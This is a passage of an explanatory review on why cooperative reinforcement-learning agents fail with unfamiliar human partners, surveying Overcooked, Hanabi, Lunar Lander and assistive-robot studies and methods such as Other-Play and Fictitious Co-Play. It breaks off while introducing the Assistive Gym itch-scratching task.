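# When cooperative AI agents meet people they were not trained with: coordination failures and safeguards in assistive robots and training simulators

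## Why does an agent that works well with its training partners fail with a stranger?

A cooperative AI agent is a program or robot that shares a task with somebody else, so that the two succeed or fail together. Examples include a robot arm that helps a person with limited movement eat or dress, and a software teammate that fills an empty seat in a crew exercise. Developers often train such agents by reinforcement learning, in which the agent repeatedly tries out actions, mostly in simulation, and a numerical reward strengthens the ones that work. The agent needs a partner for this practice, and that partner is seldom the person it will eventually work with.

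Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, observed this failure in a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two cooks carry onions to a pot and soup to a counter. One of the kitchens is a ring, where the cooks can move clockwise or anticlockwise as long as both go the same way. Agents that had trained only with other agents tended to have one fixed direction for each part of the job. People had no such preference, so the agent and the person kept colliding until the person gave way. The same agent performed very well when the other cook was a copy of itself.

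This is a *coordination breakdown*, in which two partners' actions do not fit together, though each partner might succeed with a different one. An agent's *policy* is the learned rule it uses to choose its next action from what it has observed. A *training partner* is a simulated or real partner the agent practised with while learning, and an *unseen partner* is a person or agent who was not part of that training. *Zero-shot coordination* is cooperating with an unseen partner from the first encounter. Going clockwise is a *convention*, an arbitrary way of doing a joint task that works only if both partners follow it. Such conventions arise readily in *self-play*, training in which an agent practises with copies of itself, because the copies always share them.

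Human trials are slow and noisy, so researchers usually test zero-shot coordination by *cross-play*, which pairs agents trained separately and treats them as strangers. Suppose training runs A and B each produce two policies, one for role 1 and one for role 2, and let J be a pair's expected total reward. The self-play score of A is J(A₁, A₂). The cross-play score of A and B is ½[J(A₁, B₂) + J(B₁, A₂)], the average over the two ways to assign the roles. A large gap between the self-play and cross-play scores indicates conventions specific to a single run.

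Agents from separate training runs are a rather easy substitute for strangers, since the runs typically share all their code and differ only in the random seed, the number that fixes the chance events of training. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) tested how much this inflates the agents' scores. They built 22 variants of one training method and excluded the 11 that could not play competently even with themselves. Among the rest, the average cross-play score was 4.89 within a variant and 4.85 between variants. This suggests that, for one method in one game, agents trained with different seeds can stand in for agents built by other engineers. It does not show whether they can stand in for people.

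An agent's average score can also mislead, because it may rise while the agent still does very badly with particular partners. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) call this cooperative incompatibility in *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*. In the experiments of *PopGen* (2026), self-play agents earned nothing with their worst partners in *Overcooked*. The usual formulation of zero-shot coordination assumes that both partners know exactly what the task is. In *Noisy Zero-Shot Coordination*, Anwar, Pandian and colleagues (2024) argue that this assumption holds in games but rarely elsewhere. Their example is a group of rescue robots from different manufacturers, each with slightly different sensors, meeting in an earthquake zone.

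Simulation is relevant here in two ways. Engineers train agents in simulation with a simulated human in the other role, and the simulated human may be a poor likeness of a real one. In *simulation-based training*, people practise a task in a simulator while an artificial agent, or *synthetic teammate*, takes the place of a human team member. The agent's fixed habits then also affect what the person learns. In the most cramped of the kitchens, self-play agents carried soup out by one particular route even when a person stood in it, and Carroll and colleagues noticed that people learned to keep clear. Keeping clear helps get the soup delivered, but a trainee who will later work with human colleagues would be picking up a habit from a quirk of the software.

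### The lever game

In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) reduced the problem of conventions to a game small enough to solve by hand. Two players who cannot communicate each choose one of ten levers. Nine of the levers pay 1.0 and the tenth pays 0.9. If the players choose the same lever, both receive its payoff; otherwise they get nothing.

An agent that practises with copies of itself learns to choose a lever that pays 1.0, and it scores 1.0 every time. Nine levers pay this amount and are equally good choices, so chance determines which one the agent learns in a given training run. If two agents from separate runs are paired, the probability that they learned the same lever is 9 × (1/9)² = 1/9. Their expected score together is therefore about 0.11, even though each had a perfect score in training.

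Only one lever is worth 0.9, while the other nine are worth 1.0 each and are interchangeable. Two strangers who see this, and know they have no way to agree on one of the nine, can both choose the 0.9 lever and be certain to get 0.9. Self-play never settles on that lever because agents trained together can get 1.0 by learning to choose the same one of the nine.

The 0.9 lever is the right choice with a stranger only if the stranger is likely enough to choose it too. Suppose the stranger pulls it with probability *q* and otherwise pulls one of the other nine at random. Choosing the 0.9 lever then earns 0.9*q* on average and choosing any other lever earns (1 − *q*)/9, so the 0.9 lever is better once *q* passes roughly 11 per cent, which is a low threshold. But an agent from self-play never pulls it, so the "safe" lever earns nothing with that partner. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their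 solution is for partners who have also prepared to meet strangers. People can also use cues that the game removes. Real levers have positions and colours, and two friends who have lost each other in New York can often guess where to meet.

Hu and colleagues turn this reasoning into a training objective called Other-Play. Self-play searches for the pair of policies that maximises J(π₁, π₂). Other-Play maximises the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)), where φ is a random relabelling of the game that leaves its rules and payoffs unchanged. In the lever game, φ shuffles the nine equal levers, so a partner who has learned to pull lever 3 may pull lever 7 or lever 2 instead. A policy that relies on one of the nine now averages 0.11 in training as well, so agents learn to pull the 0.9 lever, which the shuffle never moves. Over 30 training runs, Other-Play agents scored 0.9 both in training and with strangers,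 while self-play agents scored 1.0 in training but failed to coordinate with self-play agents from other runs.

In the lever game, a mismatch only wastes a turn. *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) describes a version with a penalty, which is more realistic for a robot in physical contact with a person. Two players get 2 points if they both choose the first action or both choose the second, and lose 2 if one chooses the first and the other the second. Agents trained by self-play score 2 with their training partners, but a large population of separately trained agents averages 0 when paired with each other, because half of the pairs score −2. If either player chooses a third action, the pair gets 1 point whatever the other does, which is less than self-play achieves but requires no coordination.

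### Private hints in Hanabi

The same thing happens on a larger scale in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see their partner's cards but not their own. They give each other a limited number of hints about colour or number and try to build five stacks in order, for a maximum of 25 points. Three misplayed cards end the game. Agents can easily give a hint a private meaning. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of "blue" as a signal to play the first card from the left. Hu and colleagues found one agent that hinted a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", and another, from a separate run of the same method, that took the same hint to mean "play your second card".

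Their self-play agents averaged 23.97 points when paired with themselves and 2.52 in cross-play. Other-Play, applied by relabelling the colours, raised the cross-play score to 15.32 while barely lowering the self-play score. Also training the agents to predict whether each card was playable raised cross-play to 22.07. They then recruited 20 members of a board game club, who knew Hanabi but weren't experts, to play one game with the best Other-Play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. People averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent, and lost all their lives in 45 per cent and 85 per cent of games respectively. The sample was small, but the Other-Play agent did better on 15 of the 20 decks and worse on only three.

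In that study, the self-play agent scored only 9.15 points with people, even though it scored a respectable 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in random seed.

When agents are paired with other agents, the gap between self-play and cross-play scores in Hanabi has since almost closed. Forkel and colleagues used ordinary self-play but gave the agents a larger bonus for keeping their choices random during training, then had them take the most probable action afterwards. Agents lose some of this bonus if they commit to one of several equally good options. The researchers prove that, in an idealised setting, a large enough bonus leads every training run to the same policy. In two-player Hanabi, cross-play scores rose from 15.45 to 24.45, while self-play stayed at about 24.5. With four players, cross-play scores rose from 0.31 to 24.10. In another game, Yokai, the gap closed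 only when the bonus was so large that the agents no longer learned to play effectively.

People, however, bring their own conventions, and an agent with no private code may still miss them. *The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) measured how much Hanabi players convey beyond the literal content of their hints. It compared how often the cards they played failed with the failure rate expected from the literal hints and visible cards alone. Human pairs failed 26.2 percentage points less often than expected, while the difference for pairs of simple rule-based agents was −0.6 points, effectively zero. The human games came from a website whose community publishes its own system of conventions, so casual players would probably show a smaller gap. When people played with AI partners, the gap was 16.4 points, but it varied greatly by partner. The cards people chose carried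 about the same literal risk with each of three agents, yet people failed 34.4 per cent of the time with an agent that ignored intent when choosing its hints, and as little as 14.4 per cent with one that considered it. Good results between agents therefore need not carry over to people, and *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) treats tests with independent agents, models of humans and actual players as distinct.

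### The 2019 kitchen experiment

The study by Carroll and colleagues made *Overcooked* a standard test for this problem. Its agents were small networks, each trained for a single kitchen, and it is now best read as history. Players put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, put the soup in a dish and deliver it, for 20 points shared between them. Some of the five kitchens were awkward because the cooks got in each other's way, and others because they had to divide the work sensibly.

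To get a training partner that resembled a person, the researchers recorded people playing together and kept between 12 and 17 games per kitchen. They split the recordings into two halves. On one half they trained a human model by behaviour cloning, in which a network learns to predict the recorded player's next action in each situation. This model became the training partner of a "human-aware" agent. They trained a second model on the other half to stand in for the unseen human in tests. Most human-aware agents began in self-play and gradually switched to the human model, because agents that started with a competent partner tended to let it do the cooking and never learned to do it themselves.

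In simulation, the self-play agents performed excellently when paired with themselves and far worse when paired with the unseen human model. They struggled to match even an agent that only imitated people. Training in a population of three agents did not fix this. The human-aware agent did much better than both the self-play and the population-trained agents.

Sixty people recruited online then played all five kitchens, each with one kind of agent. The human-aware agent scored higher than its rivals in three kitchens and about the same as the better rival in the other two. Its overall lead was statistically significant over both self-play (p = .01) and population training (p < .01), though smaller than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues suspect that the gap narrowed because people worked out what the self-play agents would do and adapted to them. In the two kitchens without a clear lead,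 the human model also matched human play poorly.

Before the analysis, the researchers discarded 41 recorded games, many because the person, instead of trying to cook, was blocking the agent to see what it would do. With those games included, the advantage over self-play just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = .06). Excluding them is reasonable for comparing agents on cooperative play, but they are among the more informative games for studying safety, because the agent has had no practice with a partner who stands in the way for no obvious reason.

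The reason the human model helped is also not quite certain. It behaved more randomly than a self-play partner, so it may have helped mainly by exposing the agent to a wider range of situations rather than by resembling people. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely because population-trained and planning agents, which should handle more situations, failed in the same way. They left the question open and suggested testing it by training one agent on arbitrary kitchens. Later work makes this explanation more plausible than it was in 2019. Forkel and colleagues improved cross-play in *Overcooked* with randomness alone, and *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) varies kitchens along with partners.

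### Three causes of breakdown

**Arbitrary conventions** caused the collisions in the ring, the mismatched levers and the private hints. Each task has several equally good solutions, and the agent settles on one by chance during training. More practice of the same kind does not help, because nothing in the task shows which solution a stranger uses. To work with a stranger, the agent must either be trained not to rely on an arbitrary choice, as in Other-Play, or find out which convention its partner follows.

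**Situations the agent never visited in training** cause trouble even when no conventions clash. As a self-play agent improves, its practice narrows to the states that its own habits lead to. In any other state, it does whatever its network happens to produce. In one of the 2019 kitchens, the self-play agents used only the top pot, but people used both. The agent would stand waiting for soup from the top pot while its human partner filled the bottom one. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021) describes such agents as overfitted to their training partners, much as a statistical model can fit its sample too closely.

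In *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021) looked for these gaps by writing small tests in which the right move is obvious to any human observer. In some, plates have been left on the counters or the partner has walked away from the keyboard. In others, the partner is determined to deliver the soup they are holding and the agent should get out of the way. None of the trained agents passed more than 65 per cent of the tests. The tests were reasonable, since a hand-designed planning agent passed 86 per cent of those with unusual kitchens and 95 per cent of those with unusual partners and no need for memory. Average reward, the usual measure, did not predict the test results well. For example, starting practice games from more varied situations raised test scores but lowered average reward.

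**The assumption that the partner acts optimally** is harder to see, because it is built into the training objective. Suppose that in a kitchen, the person stands near a finished soup and the agent faces a half-filled pot. The best plan for this layout is for the person to fetch an onion and the agent to fetch a dish, but the person is already reaching for a dish. An agent that plans on the person turning round for the onion will go for a dish too, and nobody fills the pot.

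In a competitive game, wrongly assuming that the other player is optimal does no harm. Against an opponent whose gain is the agent's loss, a sound program picks the action whose worst case is best. This guarantees a minimum payoff, which an opponent's mistake can only raise or leave unchanged. A cooperative agent that assumes its partner is optimal picks the action whose *best* case is best. That best case is the most it can get, so anything unexpected from the partner can only lower the payoff or leave it unchanged, for both of them. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, the competitive agent expects 3 points and gets 7 when its opponent makes a mistake, while the cooperative agent expects 8 and gets 1, the worst result in the game.

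This is why champion programs for chess and Go, trained without human opponents, were poor evidence about teamwork. The guarantee depends on the program having come close to the strategy with the best worst-case result, and it is exact only for two players with opposed interests. Mixed teams of people and agents have played well in the video games Dota and Capture the Flag, but Carroll and colleagues suggest that the agents' individual skill may explain their success. That is plausible, though they did not test it.

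A partner can also play differently from the "optimal" strategy without making a mistake. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a player who dislikes onions and wants to make tomato soup. The agent had trained with a population of partners, a remedy that later work developed in many forms, but all of those partners had played for the game's own reward. It ignored the tomatoes, added onions, and spoiled the soup. Outside games, an agent can likewise mistake a person's preference or ability for an error, for instance when a robot that scratches an itch meets a person whose arm moves in a way its simulated patients' arms never did.

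Replacing the optimal partner with a model of a human one helps only as far as the model is accurate. Carroll and colleagues also built an agent that used the human model to plan its moves. It did well with the exact model of its partner, but with a model built from the other half of the recordings, it often got stuck in a loop with its partner for the rest of the game, even though those recordings came from the same kitchens and the same pool of players.

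## Has training with more varied partners solved the problem?

Training with more varied partners has only partly solved the problem. If no single model of a human partner is accurate enough, engineers can train an agent with many different partners and hope that real people will resemble some of them. Since 2021, researchers have found several sources of varied partners, and the resulting agents have usually scored higher with people than self-play agents have. But each source leaves out some kinds of people, and an agent can score high while doing little to help its partner.

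### Different habits and skill levels

Strouse and colleagues introduced Fictitious Co-Play in 2021. It is now mostly of historical interest, although later studies still use it as a baseline. Engineers train 32 agents separately by self-play, changing only the random seed, so that the agents settle on different conventions. They save a copy of each agent before training, when it earns half its final reward, and at the end of training, to stand in for a beginner, an average player and an expert. A new agent then trains with all 96 copies. These partners no longer learn, so the new agent has to adjust to them.

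Without the less skilled copies, soup deliveries per game fell from 10.6 to 4.7 with a model of a human player, and from 8.6 to 1.0 with a partner acting at random. The researchers then recruited 114 people online, who each played 20 one-minute games with a changing series of agents. People paired with the Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered more soups than those paired with any other agent tested (p < .001), including one trained with a model of human play. They also preferred it as a partner. One likely reason is that people stood still for most of the game, which self-play agents had hardly ever encountered in a partner.

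Any list of partners becomes inadequate as the number of possible strategies grows. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with GAMMA, a system that generates new partners. One network compresses a recorded game into 16 numbers that summarise a player's style. A second network predicts the player's next action from those numbers and the game so far. Picking new numbers produces a new player, often a blend of players in the recordings, and the agent practises with a new one in every game. The recordings can come from simulated agents, people or both. If they come from both, engineers can pick numbers close to those of the human players.

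Eighty people played one-minute games with nine agents in two difficult kitchens. In one, Counter Circuit, cooks can walk around a long central counter or pass things across it. The other adds a choice between onion and tomato soup, and mixing the two can ruin the dish. The average scores were as follows.

| Training partners | Counter Circuit, original partners | Counter Circuit, generated partners | Two soups, original partners | Two soups, generated partners |
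|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious Co-Play population | 26.2 | 57.9 | 34.4 | 65.4 |
| Population chosen for incompatible conventions (CoMeDi) | 56.9 | 72.2 | 27.1 | 34.7 |
| Population rewarded for varied actions (MEP) | 76.2 | 81.1 | 64.0 | 88.3 |
| Model of human recordings | 53.5 | 59.7 | 85.3 | 77.5 |
| MEP population plus human recordings | – | 91.1 | – | 93.1 |

Generated partners usually helped. However, the gain over the MEP population in Counter Circuit was not statistically significant (p = .64), and with human recordings alone, the score in the two-soup kitchen fell. The CoMeDi row shows a limit of the method. No agent in that population had learned to use tomatoes, so the generated partners did not use them either, and the resulting agent did badly with people who did.

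In both kitchens in the table, the agent trained with a model of human play scored at least twice as much as the Fictitious Co-Play agent, the reverse of a 2021 result. Liang and colleagues used a population of eight agents instead of 32, and more human recordings, which may be enough to explain the difference. Whether training with varied simulated partners works better than training with human data seems to depend on how much of each the engineers have.

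### Changing the kitchen instead of the partner

Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, went back to ordinary self-play but varied the environment. They illustrate the idea with a small game where two agents, red and blue, start on opposite sides of a grid and earn a reward for standing on different green squares. If the squares never move, a self-play pair may settle on "red goes up, blue goes down", while a pair from another training run settles on the reverse. An agent trained with varied partners can learn to go up when its partner goes down, but this rule fails when the squares are somewhere else.

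If the squares and starting positions instead change in every game, no fixed route works, so the agents have to learn to respond to where the squares are and where their partner is going. In a layout they had never seen, agents from separate runs earned a normalised reward of 0.931, compared with 0.955 for an ideal partner. Adding a second pair of squares doubled the number of equally good solutions from two to four, and the cross-play reward fell to 0.404. This was still higher than the 0.251 for agents trained with varied partners, but changing the layout evidently does not determine which of several good solutions two strangers should choose.

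For *Overcooked*, the researchers wrote a program that takes the walls of one of the five standard kitchens, places the pots, ingredients, plates and serving counters at random, and sometimes rotates the result. It can produce about 10¹⁷ kitchens and ensures that the cooks can complete the task in each. Agents trained in these kitchens for three billion time steps without ever seeing the five standard kitchens in their original form. In cross-play, they did better in those five kitchens, on average, than agents trained specifically for them. Agents trained for a single kitchen, including Fictitious Co-Play agents, scored zero in every one of 100 new kitchens. Jha and colleagues suggest that these agents had learned sequences such as "move to the third cell from the left and interact", and had not learned how to cook and deliver soup in general.

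The human study had 80 participants, 40 in Counter Circuit and 40 in the ring-shaped kitchen. The agents trained across kitchens scored higher than Fictitious Co-Play (p < .001) but lower than E3T, a method that mixes random actions into the training partner's play and teaches the agent to predict its partner's next action. E3T had the advantage of training in the two test kitchens. People still rated the cross-kitchen agents better for cooperation and collided with them less often.

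Jha and colleagues think the lower scores and the better ratings may have the same cause. Their agents tended to get out of people's way and go along with their plans, even inefficient ones. This lowers the score in a game that counts only soups, but it could well be the better behavior for an assistive robot that works close to someone's body.

When the researchers combined their method, which varies the kitchens, with E3T's randomised partners, the cross-play score in the standard kitchens dropped from about 131 to 28. They attribute the drop to the extra noise in training. If they are right, the combination could still succeed, but it would probably need larger networks and more practice.

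### Blocking part of the task

Generating kitchens requires a simulator that engineers can redesign. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) vary the partner's behaviour without changing the simulator. They choose a state of the game to block, such as one with a cook on a particular square, and subtract a penalty α from the partner's ordinary reward *r* when it enters that state. The partner can still earn most of the reward by doing the task another way, for instance by walking round the other side of the counter. Blocking a different state produces a partner with different habits. In practice, the penalty rises gradually as the partner approaches the blocked state, which gave better results than penalising exact visits only.

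Two policies are trained together. The first receives the blocked state as an input and trains with copies of itself under the penalised reward. The second, which is the agent intended for use, earns the ordinary reward. It trains partly with copies of itself and partly with blocked partners controlled by the first policy, without receiving the state they avoid as an input. It needs both kinds of training, since its cross-play score in Counter Circuit was 168 with both, 69 without copies of itself and 38 without the blocked partners.

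Some blocks make a partner useless, since a cook who avoids picking up plates cannot serve soup. The system therefore estimates how much each block would reduce the reward, ΔV, and chooses it with a probability proportional to exp(−βΔV). The number β rises from 0 to 1 during training, so all blocks are about equally likely at first and the most damaging ones become rarer. This is sensible if the aim is a high score with competent players. It is a drawback for assistive robots, because the agent trains less and less often with partners who cannot perform an essential step.

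Kang and colleagues first tested state blocking in a game where four agents start in the middle of a small grid and must reach four different goals. There are 24 ways to divide the goals. Self-play agents scored 990 with their training partners but 77 in cross-play, while Fictitious Co-Play reached 236 in cross-play and state blocking reached 957. The researchers then had 40 people each play 35 one-minute games of *Overcooked*, one with each of seven kinds of agent in each of the five standard kitchens. The state-blocking agent had the highest average score in every kitchen (p < .001). It also had the fewest collisions per delivery and the best ratings for smooth coordination.

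Fictitious Co-Play had also performed best with human partners across five kitchens in 2021, but it was compared with fewer and older methods. State blocking was compared with six, including Fictitious Co-Play, GAMMA and training across kitchens. This comparison was not entirely even, because Kang and colleagues tuned the size of the penalty and the number of blocked states separately for each kitchen, but ran the other methods largely as their developers had published them.

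### Partners who adapt in return

Most of the simulated partners in these populations keep to one strategy whatever the agent does, whereas people change theirs in response. If a person and an agent each try to adapt to the other, they can fail to coordinate, like two people in a corridor who keep stepping to the same side. In *Nested Training for Mutual Adaptation in Human-AI Teaming*, presented at the AAMAS conference on multi-agent systems, Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026) propose training agents in stages to prepare them for partners who adapt.

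Their version of *Overcooked* has three possible salads. Each one needs an ingredient from both cooks, who cannot talk, so they must settle on the same salad by watching each other. The training has three levels:

- **Level 0** consists of hand-written partners that never adapt, each with a fixed choice of salad.
- **Level 1** agents train with several level 0 partners without knowing which one they have. They learn to wait until the partner's choice is clear and then follow it.
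- **Level 2** agents train with level 1 partners, whose policies no longer change. If both cooks waited, nothing would happen, so the level 2 agent learns to choose first and let its partner follow.

When two adaptive agents learn together instead, they develop private conventions. Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026), in *NestRL*, the extended version of the conference paper, found that such agents succeeded in every game with their training partners but in 18.75 per cent of games with unseen ones. *NestRL* also proves that nested training avoids this under certain assumptions. If the level 0 partners use no private code and a single policy exists that responds ideally to all of them, an agent that earns the highest possible average reward must respond ideally to each one. It therefore cannot be relying on a private code, which by the paper's definition works only with a partner who shares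 it. The same reasoning applies at the next level.

The proof covers the partners in the training set and assumes that learning reaches the best possible policy. It gives no guarantee about a person who adapts in some other way. Biswas and colleagues also cite a 2022 result by Loftin and Oliehoek that no learning algorithm can guarantee cooperation with every possible adaptive partner.

In the conference paper, the nested agent succeeded in 90 per cent of games with eight simulated adaptive partners it had not trained with, against 57.5 per cent for the next best method. In the extended version, the rival methods succeeded about 95 per cent of the time with partners that did not adapt, but only 35 to 56 per cent of the time with partners that did. Retraining the rival networks by the nested procedure raised their success with adaptive partners to between 68 and 92 per cent. Most of the benefit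 therefore seems to come from the training partners, and less of it from the design of the network.

The extended version also includes a study in which 25 people each played two rounds of five games with the nested agent and two with PACE, which the researchers considered the strongest rival. The teams completed their salad in 79.6 per cent of games with the nested agent and 52.0 per cent with PACE (p = .024). Success rose over the course of a round with the nested agent and stayed flat with PACE, as one would expect if the agent and the person were adjusting to each other. People rated the nested agent more adaptive but not significantly more proactive. The size of the advantage is uncertain because the study had so few participants.

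The agent usually led, committing to a salad before its partner in about 80 per cent of games. When it did, its simulated partners adopted its choice 84 per cent of the time. It had learned to lead with partners who were prepared to wait and follow, so this habit may work less well with someone who has a reason to prefer another salad or who also likes to lead.

#### Working out what a partner can do

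A partner may also be unable to follow. In a second version of the task, each simulated partner can make only some of the salads, and the agent has to infer which ones. It learned to find out by picking up one ingredient and holding it. A partner able to use that ingredient fetched the matching one after a median of 12 time steps, compared with 29 for a partner that could not. The agent succeeded in 77 per cent of games overall, while rivals trained in their usual way succeeded in 28 to 41 per cent.

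It was much less successful when its first guess was wrong. It then switched to a suitable salad 61 per cent of the time, and 21 per cent of those games succeeded. None succeeded without a switch, so the team recovered from roughly one wrong guess in eight. A wrong guess in this game wastes an ingredient or some time, but a care robot that tested a person's abilities by trial and error would need safer tests.

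### Human delays and limited perception

The methods described so far vary what a partner chooses to do. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (Simmons, De Ath and Everson, October 2026) instead varies what a partner is physically able to do. Simulated partners ordinarily see each change immediately and can press a button on every frame, which no person can do. The paper gives them reaction times and perceptual limits taken from research on human physiology.

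The task is *Lunar Lander*, a simple game in which players land a spacecraft gently between two flags. One partner controls the main engine, which slows the descent, and the other controls the side thrusters, which tilt and steer the craft. Neither can land it alone or override the other. They share a reward that increases as the craft gets closer, slower and more upright. Using fuel reduces the reward slightly, landing adds up to 100 points, and crashing subtracts 100.

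The delay model has three parts, each with an average that varies from partner to partner:

- **Processing time** of 80 to 110 milliseconds. The partner acts on a view of the game that is out of date by this much.
- **Movement time** of 60 to 80 milliseconds between deciding on an action and carrying it out.
- **Recovery time** of 120 to 150 milliseconds after an action, before the partner can begin another.

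The actual delays also vary from one action to the next. They follow a bell curve with a longer tail on the slow side, because people's attention occasionally lapses. The partner must hold each control it presses for at least 80 milliseconds.

The partner's perception is also limited. People notice a change in speed or angle only if it is large enough relative to the last value they noticed, a regularity known as Weber's law. If *v* is the last speed the partner registered, it registers a new speed only when the difference reaches max(0.02, *w*|*v*|), where *w* is between 0.07 and 0.11 depending on the partner. A similar rule applies to tilt. Small changes add up until they cross the threshold, so the partner's perception of the game is often slightly wrong but never far off.

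Each partner first learns to fly the whole craft alone under these limits. The researchers then freeze the partner's policy and let it control only the side thrusters. They train the agent that controls the main engine with 45 such partners.

Simmons and colleagues tested whether the simulated partners resembled people by having 20 volunteers from their department and its wider circle play alone, then comparing 22 features of their play with those of the simulated players. On a measure of overall difference, the constrained players were 4.12 away from people and the unconstrained ones 7.41, while two random halves of the human group differed by 1.19. People pressed the side thrusters 0.94 times a second, compared with 1.62 for the constrained players and 6.12 for the unconstrained ones. But although the model was built around human delay, the constrained players corrected a tilt in 131 milliseconds,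 less than half the 286 that people took and slightly less than the unconstrained players took.

In cross-play, the agents trained with constrained partners performed about as well with the same unfamiliar partners as agents from Fictitious Co-Play and another population method. They were the only agents that did better with other kinds of partner (266.6 points) than with the kind they had trained with (203.4). But the researchers point out that this difference means less than it appears to, because the constrained partners were the hardest for all the agents.

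That difficulty is perhaps the most useful finding. Fictitious Co-Play agents averaged 280 points with new partners of the type they had trained with, but about 183 with the constrained partners. Agents that had trained for constrained partners scored only 203 with them. Part of the loss is therefore unavoidable, since a slower teammate makes the landing harder, and practice recovered only some of the rest. Scores also varied far more among the constrained partners than within any other group. Training partners who are all quick and sharp-eyed can seem diverse but still lack differences that are common among people.

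When the paper appeared, its main human study had not yet been run. The plan was for one hundred participants to play alone and with four types of agent, using ten separately trained agents of each type. So the claim that constrained partners prepare an agent for real people remains untested.

### Does a high score mean that the partners are working together?

A team can score well while its members ignore each other if one cook can make soup alone. A person can also make up for a poor partner by doing more of the work. *Who is Helping Whom?* (Biswas, Palod and colleagues, 2025) therefore measured how much each partner's actions depended on the other's.

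They translate a recorded game into a list of actions, each with the conditions it requires and the facts it makes true. Putting an onion on the counter makes "onion on counter" true, and picking one up from there requires it. If one partner's action creates a condition that the other's later action uses, the two actions form an interdependent pair. A pair is *constructive* only if the object ends up as part of the goal, as when the onion goes into a soup that the team serves, and doesn't simply go back and forth. Exchanges between two cooks who keep returning the same onion to each other therefore don't count.

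Biswas and colleagues paired leading agents with models of human players and with real people in *Overcooked*. Interdependence was consistently low, even in teams with high rewards, and reward did not reliably indicate how much the partners cooperated. The agents often failed to respond when a partner tried to start a joint strategy. The problem was worst in kitchens where cooperation was optional. The researchers attribute it to training. Agents receive no reward for a handover unless both partners do their part, so they seldom discover its value before they have settled into working alone. In preliminary experiments, rewarding constructive interdependence during training increased it without lowering the task reward.

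Low interdependence may be a reasonable choice with a stranger. Working separately is less efficient in some kitchens, but it is also less likely to go wrong if the partner fails to cooperate. The interdependence measure also tracks objects that pass between partners, so stepping aside does not obviously count toward it. The collision counts that Jha and Kang and their colleagues reported capture some of what it misses. Even so, the study undermines the common assumption that if a team scores well, its agent cooperates well with people.

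### Do scores between agents predict scores with people?

Researchers choose which methods to develop largely by their cross-play scores, but the evidence that these scores predict results with people is mixed. Strouse and colleagues found that the agent that scored best with simulated partners also did best with people. State blocking also came first in both kinds of test. In the study by Jha and colleagues, however, training across kitchens had a higher average cross-play score than E3T over five kitchens, but scored lower with people in two of those kitchens.

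The methods also rank differently from one study to another. Kang and colleagues ran cross-play for three of the older methods in the same two kitchens that Jha and colleagues used with people. Averaged over both kitchens, Fictitious Co-Play scored about 137, training across kitchens 114 and E3T 68. With people, the order was reversed. In Counter Circuit, GAMMA scored below Fictitious Co-Play in Kang's cross-play, at 74 against 107, but people in the experiment by Liang and colleagues scored more than twice as much in that kitchen when the agent had trained with generated partners. The teams trained their agents for very different lengths of time and with different code, which could account for much of the disagreement. Even so, a ranking that changes this easily is a weak basis for predicting how an agent will do with people.

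Using a model of a human player as the test partner creates a different problem. Liang and colleagues note that an agent trained with such a model can learn to exploit its quirks, and they did not use the model to evaluate agents trained with it. Their agent that combined simulated and human data did little better than the older human-model agent when both played with a model of a person, but with real people in Counter Circuit it scored 91.1 to the older agent's 53.5. The study planned by Simmons and colleagues should be more informative because it is designed to compare how the same trained agents rank in cross-play and with 100 people.

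A robot can also get variety directly from people, by reusing what it learned with an earlier human team. Researchers tried this in 2026 in a search-and-rescue task with 20 participants, using the robot's experience with one previous team. Coordination improved in the early stages, so experience with one person can help with the next. But some of the reused actions were unsafe in harder scenarios. An action that suited the first team's circumstances can be dangerous in others, and a robot that has data from only one team has little evidence for telling which circumstances make it dangerous.

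Training with more varied partners raises agents' average performance with strangers in short computer games, and the best recent agents also collide with people less often. There is little evidence of benefits beyond this. The participants were volunteers who could operate the controls, and in Liang's study 83 per cent of them were 37 or younger. The studies also compare averages, which can hide failures with particular people. None of the methods enables an agent to recognise when a person is unlike anyone it has trained with.

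## What happens when an assistive robot meets a user who moves differently?

An assistive robot usually does worse with a user who moves differently from the simulated people it trained with, and some ordinary-looking movements make it fail completely. In the cooking game *Overcooked*, mismatched partners serve a few soups fewer. A similar mismatch could hurt someone when a robot is scratching, washing or lifting them, so researchers have mostly studied these failures in simulation, where they can change one thing about the user and measure how much worse the robot does. Trials with physical robots and real users are rarer and raise further problems.

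The simulated tests cover only some of the ways a user can move differently. Depending on the study, the unfamiliar user has an itch in a new place, a heavier body, weaker joints or a preference for slower contact. Except in one study that set out to make the robot fail, these users still try to help, because they were rewarded during training when the task went well.

### The itch-scratching task

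*Assistive Gym* (Erickson, Gangaram and colleagues, 2019) introduced an open-source physics simulator in which robots practise six kinds of personal care: scratching an itch, bathing, feeding, giving a drink, dressing and repositioning an arm. The robots trained in that paper are now of historical interest, but later researchers used the itch-scratching task to study how robots deal with unfamiliar users.

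In this task, a person sits in a wheelchair with an itch at a random point on the right arm. The robot has to reach the itch with a small tool, press with less than 10 newtons (about the weight of a litre of water) and make small scratching motions. A trial lasts 20 seconds, with ten decisions a second. The simulator gives the person one of three impairments: a tremor, joint strength as low as a quarter of normal, or a range of motion reduced by up to half.

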